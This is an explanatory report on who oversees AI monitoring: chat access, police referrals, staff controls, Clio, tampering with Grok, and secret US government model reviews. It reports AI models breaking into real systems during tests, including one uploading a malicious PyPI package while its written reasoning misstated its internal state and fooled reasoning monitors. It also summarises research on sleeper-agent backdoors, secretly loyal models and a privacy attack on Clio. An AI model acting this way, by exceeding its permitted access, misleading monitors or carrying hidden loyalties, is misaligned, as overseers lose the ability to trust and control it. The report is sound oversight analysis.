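# Who oversees the overseers when AI companies and governments monitor AI systems

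## What AI companies and governments can see, and why their access needs oversight

People consult AI models run by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their work, health and private troubles, and these models increasingly act on people's behalf. The companies store conversations, scan them for signs of danger and test new models before release. Governments see some of the same material through police warrants and tips from the companies. Government testers also examine the models directly, in the United States partly through a classified review before release.

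Companies and governments have good reasons to monitor AI systems. Monitoring also gives a fairly small number of people access to other people's conversations and to the inner workings of widely used systems, mostly out of public view. People have long asked who oversees police forces, auditors and spy agencies, and the same question now applies to those who monitor AI.

### Monitoring data and model internals

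Monitoring data is the record of what an AI system and its users do. It includes conversations, the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser), the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and the flags that safety software raises. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups about how much this data can reveal. Users sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and the company may also keep its own inferences about them. An agent with access to someone's email or browser may reach private messages, screenshots and login credentials.

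OpenAI uses such data to identify threats of violence. Its software flags ChatGPT conversations that may point to violence, trained staff read them in context, and the company notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In one case, OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A 36-year-old farmer then spent 54 days in custody, accused of using the chatbot to discuss killing his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

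Model internals are the weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model), the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes an input), the training records and any unreleased versions. Anthropic used model internals in September 2026 when it assessed several incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Researchers examined its activations and found weak signs that some of these statements did not match the model's internal state or overstated the model's confidence. Anthropic had at first relied on the written reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment.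 It changed its view after this analysis and after experiments in which researchers re-ran the models from chosen points with altered evidence. An outsider with only the transcript could not have examined the activations or run these experiments.

Privileged access is the ability to read or change material of either kind that outsiders cannot see. Holders of this access differ considerably in what they can normally read or change.

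| Who | Monitoring data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Everything the company keeps, subject to its own rules | Everything, subject to its own rules |
| Contracted evaluators | Transcripts the company agrees to share, for a limited time | Usually the use of a model, seldom its weights |
| Government testers | Records of their own tests | Use of a model, sometimes before release |
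| Police with a warrant | What the company has kept on a user, or the identity behind a prompt | Normally nothing |
| The public | Published counts, reports and a few transcripts | Nothing, unless the maker publishes the weights |

The access that independent evaluators get depends on what they can negotiate with the AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms: six days on the premises, about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, a range of dates that OpenAI chose, and a right for OpenAI to remove non-public information from the published account. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing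 important to its conclusions, apart from omissions it noted in the text.

Police usually ask for a known suspect's records, but in a "reverse search" they give the company a prompt and ask who typed it. Abdalla describes a US case in which a ChatGPT user shared some prompts with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat, and the government then asked OpenAI to identify the user. A company can answer such a request only if it has kept the data and can link it to a person. Product teams decide how long to store chats, so they also decide, well before any judge is involved, what a warrant can obtain.

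### Four failures

People with privileged access to an AI system can do wrong by misusing what they see, hiding it, altering the system, or failing to look.

Most people probably think first of misuse, such as an employee reading a former partner's chats or an official passing details of an unreleased model to a competitor. Improper uses can closely resemble proper ones. The request in the ChatGPT case concerned child safety, and Abdalla considers it well scoped and useful. But a government could use the same technique to find everyone who had asked a chatbot about a protest.

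A company hides what it sees when it buries a bad safety finding, and an agency does so when it classifies its own mistakes. Outsiders can seldom prove this because they lack the records, but they can notice selective disclosure. The problem is that whoever holds the records also chooses which parts to release. OpenAI did not break down its 200 referrals by country, kind of threat or outcome, as Rijo points out, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were mistaken. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. Neither omission is evidence of bad faith.

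At least twice in 2025, someone at Elon Musk's AI company xAI or with access to its systems changed how the chatbot Grok handled political topics by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, and Fortune (2025) reported that users spotted the instruction because xAI had let them read the prompt. In May someone bypassed the company's code review and made Grok give a set response on a political topic. The resulting answers included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised more checks on its employees and began to publish its prompts on the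 code-sharing site GitHub, according to a statement printed by VentureBeat. These changes were easy to catch because a system prompt is plain text, but a change to the model's weights would leave no text for users to read.

A company can fail to check its own records without any bad intentions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by its models. The earliest of the three dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review of 141,006 test runs until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found all three by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic conceded that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The review missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which staff found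 in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no further case as serious. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the on-call staff who looked at it saw no need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse or leave it unaddressed. If a company deletes chats early, its employees have less to snoop on, but its safety team also has less to examine. Publishing a system prompt exposes tampering but doesn't reveal test results the company has withheld.

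### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Now authorities owe an account to citizens instead. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* before giving a definition he wrote in 2007 for the study of the European Union.

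Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is another specific party, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, vetoes, resignation or bad publicity. Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because this possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information, even if nobody imposes any consequences.

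This sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which an accountable official is simply honest and responsive. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls the everyday sense "accountability as a virtue" and the narrower one "accountability as a mechanism." The second is more useful for AI monitoring because one can check which parts of the mechanism are missing.

Transparency meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but will decide for itself which findings are meaningful enough to share. The report may well be informative, but publication alone gives nobody the right to question the company about its figures or make it change anything. METR's visit to OpenAI came closer to meeting the definition, because METR served as a specific forum that asked questions and published a judgment.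 Yet OpenAI had invited METR and could choose not to invite anyone next time. METR wrote that it was conscious of this risk while drafting and redacting, and that it influenced some judgment calls, though it stood by its conclusions. METR also couldn't impose a penalty. Others could, and that same week the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena. Bovens's definition allows one body to investigate and another to impose consequences. In many countries, for example, ombudsmen and audit offices can expose mismanagement but must leave it to parliament to force a change.

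Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, so it depends on records that still exist, unedited, when the forum asks for them.

### Reasons for secrecy

Much of the trouble comes from secrecy, but publishing everything would not be a good solution because much of the material would do harm if it were made public.

Privacy is the clearest reason this access needs oversight. Publishing users' chats would violate everyone's privacy, where a snooping employee violates the privacy of a few. Giving all the chats to the state would be hardly better. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) want companies to report far more about how people use AI, but even they warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom.

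Security is another reason to withhold transcripts, because a full transcript of a break-in records a working way into somebody's systems. When Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, it withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations concerned, and promised a lightly redacted version of only one.

The trade-secret argument for withholding information is more mixed. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI let METR quote at most thirty snippets of its models' raw reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others. A company has a real interest in keeping its methods from rivals, but the public also had an interest in seeing that evidence.

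Safety tests also lose much of their value once they are known. A developer can train a model on a published test, and the model may then pass without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, measured its models' tendency to reason towards convenient conclusions on a held-out test, one not used in training.

Any of these reasons can be used as an excuse, and outsiders who cannot see the material cannot tell when that is happening. But a company can show records to selected outsiders without making them public. METR's team, for example, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts that the public may never see. The public then has to trust METR, which relied heavily on AI agents for its analysis and called them often unreliable.

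### The regress

An evaluator, court or committee that receives secret material can misuse it, hide it, tamper with it or leave it unread. So it needs a monitor too, and that monitor needs another. The Roman poet Juvenal's question "Who will guard the guards?" is now the usual name for this problem.

Oversight of AI monitoring has to start with software, because software does much of the monitoring. No staff could read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic filtered them automatically and had Claude review the remaining 9.2 million. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. Anthropic found that these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's surroundings as simulated. Engineers therefore have to check the monitors, managers have to check the engineers,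 and someone outside the company has to check the managers.

Adding more overseers creates new risks. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, point out that people who oversee AI systems need far-reaching privileges, which makes their accounts attractive to attackers. An overseer may also depend on the party it oversees. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues for an independent layer between company and state, and offers Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about posts, as a model. A founding member of the Board wrote the essay and concedes that Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. Such dependence can lead to capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve those it is meant to check.

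There are several proposals for overseeing the overseers without an endless chain of them. One is to end the chain with voters or a court; the US court that rules in secret on foreign intelligence surveillance is a long-running test of that idea. Another is to have monitors check one another, and economists have worked out conditions under which each then has a reason to report honestly. Overseers can also plant test cases with known answers to see whether a monitor catches them. For some narrow questions, a mathematical proof may provide part of the oversight, if the holder of secret data can publish something that anyone can verify without seeing the data.

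## How AI companies control their own staff's access

Employers are usually the first check on people with privileged access. An AI company decides which of its staff may open a conversation, what they may do about it and who reviews their work. OpenAI has published a fairly full account of this process, so its rules are the easiest to follow from start to finish.

### From a flag to a police report

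Software reads the conversation first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. No employee has to see anything at this stage, but whoever sets the software's thresholds decides how much staff will later read. Outsiders don't know the thresholds or the error rate. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000, a service with 500 million users would flag 5,000 innocent people.

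Trained reviewers then read what the software flagged. They also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so a single flag can expose much more than the message that caused it. OpenAI describes the reviewers' access as limited, confined to secure systems and subject to confidentiality duties. It gives no figures for how many reviewers it has, how many chats they open or how often they break the rules. Anthropic's published rule, which is broadly similar, bars staff from reading users' chats by default but allows designated safety staff to do so to enforce its usage policy.

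A reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. A user will normally notice a ban and can appeal, though only to OpenAI. In April 2026 the company wrote that it reviews such appeals, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated a week later, says the company "may reassess."

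If OpenAI decides to notify the police, the user may never find out. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to tell users before it gives their data to a government that has demanded it, except where the law forbids this or in exceptional cases such as emergencies. The promise does not mention reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. The policy also requires police to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of chats, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but no judge is involved when OpenAI volunteers the chats.

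The published figures suggest that voluntary reports to the police have become common. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as in the previous half-year. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the next three months. The periods differ, and nobody outside the company knows how much of a conversation each referral contained, but more chats may now reach the police through the company's own reports than through warrants. Outsiders also know more about the requests than about the referrals. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported disclosing data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and only one of ten emergency requests.

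Anthropic also reports users. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals in six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. The company probably had good reason to call the police, but it was judging a threat against its own leader.

Companies may also keep a conversation longer if it is flagged. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms let it keep flagged chats for up to two years and their automated safety scores for up to seven, although it normally removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. Google's privacy notice for its Gemini app has allowed it to keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, separated from the user's account. OpenAI preserves data for 90 days on a valid government request, and for another 90 if the government asks again. Users cannot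 confirm that a company has deleted their data.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but made no police report because it did not see "credible and imminent planning".

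Some employees disagreed at the time because they thought her descriptions of gun violence showed real intent. They urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

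By the time O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. It no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it reports the account. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found the account today, under the new protocol. But the published test is still whether the danger is "imminent and credible". Someone who knew only those words could not have predicted that OpenAI would report the account in 2026 when it had not in 2025.

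Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting in February 2026. Hindsight also distorts the case, because the public hears about the flagged user who went on to kill but seldom about flagged users who wrote similar things and harmed no one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

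OpenAI then resisted several outside attempts to examine the decision. British Columbia's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province sued in California. Its privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked a Canadian court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that the American lawsuits belonged in Canada.

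In California, OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed, partly on privacy grounds. On December 3 the judge refused and ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. She noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest and that the province itself opposed sealing, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs are also evidence about OpenAI's own product, since they show how ChatGPT answered someone who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems.

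### Whether companies should report more

The best argument for more reporting is that a company may be the only one that knows of a danger. In Florida, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, describes his plan to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her and himself if she refused to take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

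OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026, and detectives compared them with texts he had sent her. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation. The case is stronger than one based on a chatbot conversation alone because the police also had the texts and calls as evidence.

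The privacy argument is that people who have violent thoughts and want help may stop mentioning them once they know that someone may report them, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can talk them down. APPSO compares this to the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court held in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI's reviewers work mostly from text and answer to OpenAI, whereas therapists know their patients and work under professional rules that outsiders enforce.

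Mistakes are also harmful, and incomplete records make them more likely. The Florida file contained the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises *USA Today*'s reporting. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains about the same gap. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell whether the user was answering a question, continuing a story or following the chatbot's lead.

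Lawmakers could make reporting mandatory instead of leaving the decision to companies. US law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, and OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A duty like this works less well for threats, because the meaning of a violent sentence depends on the user's intent, while an illegal image is illegal regardless of intent. A company penalized for missing threats but not for false alarms would probably report far too many people.

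OpenAI also has responses short of calling the police. It may notify parents when a teenager on a linked account seems to be in acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In October it said it would let ChatGPT end conversations fixated on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). None of these would replace a police report when someone is about to kill, but they might suit many doubtful cases.

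The law on voluntary reports is unsettled too. The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, restricts when certain providers may disclose users' communications and makes an exception for emergencies. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT. If other courts conclude that it doesn't, companies will lose an argument for withholding chats. Users may also lose a legal limit on what companies can disclose voluntarily, which would make the companies' own policies even more important.

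### Controls on what staff can see

Companies try to enforce these policies with controls borrowed mostly from ordinary computer security. The simplest control ties access to a person's job, so that a safety reviewer can open flagged chats but a salesperson cannot. It doesn't stop a reviewer from misusing access that the job requires. Hospitals have the same problem. After the attack on Vancouver's Lapu Lapu Day festival in 2025, 36 healthcare workers committed 71 acts of snooping, according to an investigation listed in OIPC's *Newsroom*, the news page of British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

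Outsiders may also recruit someone who already has access. Ditz and colleagues count bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees among the threats to the people who oversee AI. In 2019, US prosecutors alleged that a Twitter engineer had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi Arabia.

Two-person approval forces a lone wrongdoer to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. The second person adds little protection if they approve everything or take orders from the first. Companies also tend to reserve this control for their most valuable assets, because it would slow down routine work such as reviewing flagged chats. The control has limits even for weights, and also in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders who already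 had access to the systems that process the weights.

A log records who opened or changed what, and when. To stop staff from hiding what they did, a company can send each entry to a separate system that accepts additions but no edits, and give control of that system to people who cannot open users' chats. The log helps only if somebody reads it and it captures the right events. A 2024 US indictment alleges that a Google engineer avoided immediate detection by copying AI trade secrets into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those to a personal account.

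Logging changes how people behave, sometimes for the worse. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence that employees resist some of it. They also warn that the records often contain information about users, so a log meant to protect privacy may itself need protection. An outsider who receives an extract from a log must trust that nothing is missing, unless the company can prove this cryptographically.

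Companies can also separate the people who monitor from the people who ship products, so that a manager with a launch deadline does not decide whether a warning matters. This separation usually ends a few levels up the management hierarchy. Ditz and colleagues describe oversight staff as reporting to a superior and taking instructions from them, and at an AI company both groups eventually report to the same chief executive. The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police had to persuade senior leaders, who could overrule them without explaining why to anyone outside the company.

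### Clio: showing staff only the patterns

Many questions about how people use AI do not require reading anyone's chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio to answer such questions, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in 2024. Clio works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts a few attributes, such as the topic, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software turns these summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
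3. Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations.
4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse, and a further check by Claude removes descriptions that might identify someone.

Clio might show an analyst that many people ask for help with job applications, without showing any of the applications. To measure its accuracy, the researchers generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test didn't measure how well Clio protects privacy.

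*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio's privacy protections. The attacker adds chats written to be grouped with the target's chat, so that Clio's description of the group includes the target's details. In tests on artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom could extract their medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. Claude's check often missed the leaks. The attack requires access to Clio's output, which outsiders rarely have in full but an employee might.

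Urania, a system Google researchers described in 2025, offers a stronger guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise so that including or removing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance δ. When ε is small, even an attacker who controls all the other records learns little about the remaining one. The noise makes the results less detailed, and the guarantee weakens as analysts run more queries on the same data.

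Anthropic also uses Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. For agents that operate a computer, it has extended Clio with a method that summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, to find harmful patterns that no single action reveals.

Aggregation cannot replace reviewing flagged chats, because a system that hides small groups will also hide a lone user planning a murder. Anthropic's safety staff therefore use a version of Clio whose results they can trace to individual accounts. To protect against misuse, the company again limits access by role and keeps logs.

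### The power to change a model

Reading chats harms the people who wrote them, but editing a model can affect everyone who uses it, so access controls have to cover both. The change that made Grok talk about "white genocide" shows that an edit can take little effort. xAI said the change was unauthorised and was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, but did not publicly name the person responsible.

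Besides publishing Grok's system prompts, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. These are sensible remedies for a rogue edit, but users cannot confirm that Grok is running the published prompt. Review also does little about bad changes that the company makes itself. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. This time xAI traced the posts to one of its own updates rather than to a rogue employee. The update had brought back old instructions and had been live for about 16 hours.

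A change made in training would be more dangerous than an edited prompt. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the danger of "secret loyalties", in which someone covertly trains a model to serve one person or small group while it appears to serve everyone. The culprit might be a chief executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy.

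Forethought points out that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems doing the same work would not refuse if someone had trained them to obey. A secretly loyal model could behave normally in every test and act only when it saw an opportunity. Experiments make this plausible. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that models trained to misbehave on a trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. Forethought adds that as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, a loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors, and few humans would be in a position to notice. Governments and armies might then adopt these successors without knowing about that loyalty.

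Under one set of proposals, companies would publish rules for how their models should behave, including a rule against helping anyone seize power, and let outside experts audit the models for hidden loyalties. Security would be strong enough to stop anyone from secretly altering a model, including senior executives, whom ordinary insider controls often exempt. Companies would also share information about their capabilities more widely, and armies would buy AI from several suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control everything.

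There are several objections to this argument. No one has found a secret loyalty in a deployed model, and the full scenario assumes AI far more capable and more trusted than anything in use when the paper was written. Many people work on a large training run, and any of them might notice something odd or talk. The paper's reply is that automation removes these people. That is plausible, but it makes the danger depend on how companies automate. The safeguards also carry risks, since every auditor with access to the weights is another person who might steal or alter them.

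Audits can uncover a model's hidden goal, at least in the laboratory. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The hidden goal was much simpler than loyalty to a person, and the teams knew there was something to find, so a real case would probably be harder.

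Outside evaluators often lack the access that the successful teams had. A METR evaluator writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to tie every question to that risk in advance. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might reveal where someone could insert a secret loyalty. The evaluator favours "total research transparency", under which outsiders could see everything a company's researchers see, apart from the weights and customer data, and could run the same experiments. This would make secret loyalties much harder to insert, but it would also require companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the evaluator expects a more limited system built on outside audits.

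## Government review of AI models in secret

The US government has begun to examine the most capable American models before their release, under a largely secret procedure. The procedure comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order is mainly about cybersecurity and followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

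### How the order works

The order's text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. They included the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The review has four steps:

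1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
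4. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no limit on how long the public must then wait, so a full review could delay a launch by well over a month.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that storing details of unreleased models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order therefore calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agencies plan to keep models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who opens them, and limit employees' access during the review. The logs could help catch an official who copies a model, but Axios does not report who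 would read them.

The NSA is a natural choice for judging hacking tools because it has long experience with them, but it also has a stake in the result. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with companies to make the best models widely available to agency staff. The NSA's director therefore helps control the release of models that the NSA may want to use. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to giving this role to an agency whose culture is built around secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Hickok also points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

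### What the government has published

The order is public, while the benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework, which sets out how companies and agencies deal with each other during a review, is not public, although the order did not classify it and many observers expected to read it.

On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to broadcast something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials briefed a group of companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's sources said these companies had not seen the framework's details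 before the briefing.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' sources said that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some makers of open models, though spared a review, fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Nolan adds that the exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

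The secrecy also favours large companies over small ones, because a company that has read the rules can plan for them. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the government to publish the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had been publishing assessments of AI models. In June, soon after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause these reports while agencies implemented it, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was in a weak position to resist. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new head, the former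 Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, as Transformer recounts in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Members of both parties complained. In a letter, Republican Senator Budd urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Democratic Congressman Ro Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

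The pause was either partial or temporary. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI (now renamed CAISSI), has since posted assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But any laboratory can test open-weight models, so outsiders need CAISI's findings more for closed American models, especially before release.

### Reasons for secrecy and for a voluntary scheme

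The government has a good reason to classify the benchmark. As Hickok acknowledges, a published benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models to pass it.

These arguments are much weaker when applied to the framework. Knowing when a review starts, or how a company can object to a decision, does not help a hacker. Some details, such as how agencies store the models, may deserve protection, but the White House could remove those and publish the rest.

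The scheme is voluntary for political and legal reasons. An earlier draft would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew it on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A president also cannot create a licensing system alone. An essay in Just Security argues that a mandatory scheme would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

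A voluntary scheme is quick to set up and easy to change, but a developer with a dangerous model can decline to take part. The opposite worry is that companies may not feel free to refuse, and two cases from June 2026 make this more serious.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

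Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It also said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic had given her the report and had an interest in downplaying the flaw. The government could have answered with its own evidence but did not publish the order or its reasons.

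The legal authority for the Anthropic directive has to be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often does this by letter to chip exporters, but had never used such a letter so broadly. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that export law does not fit the directive well. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

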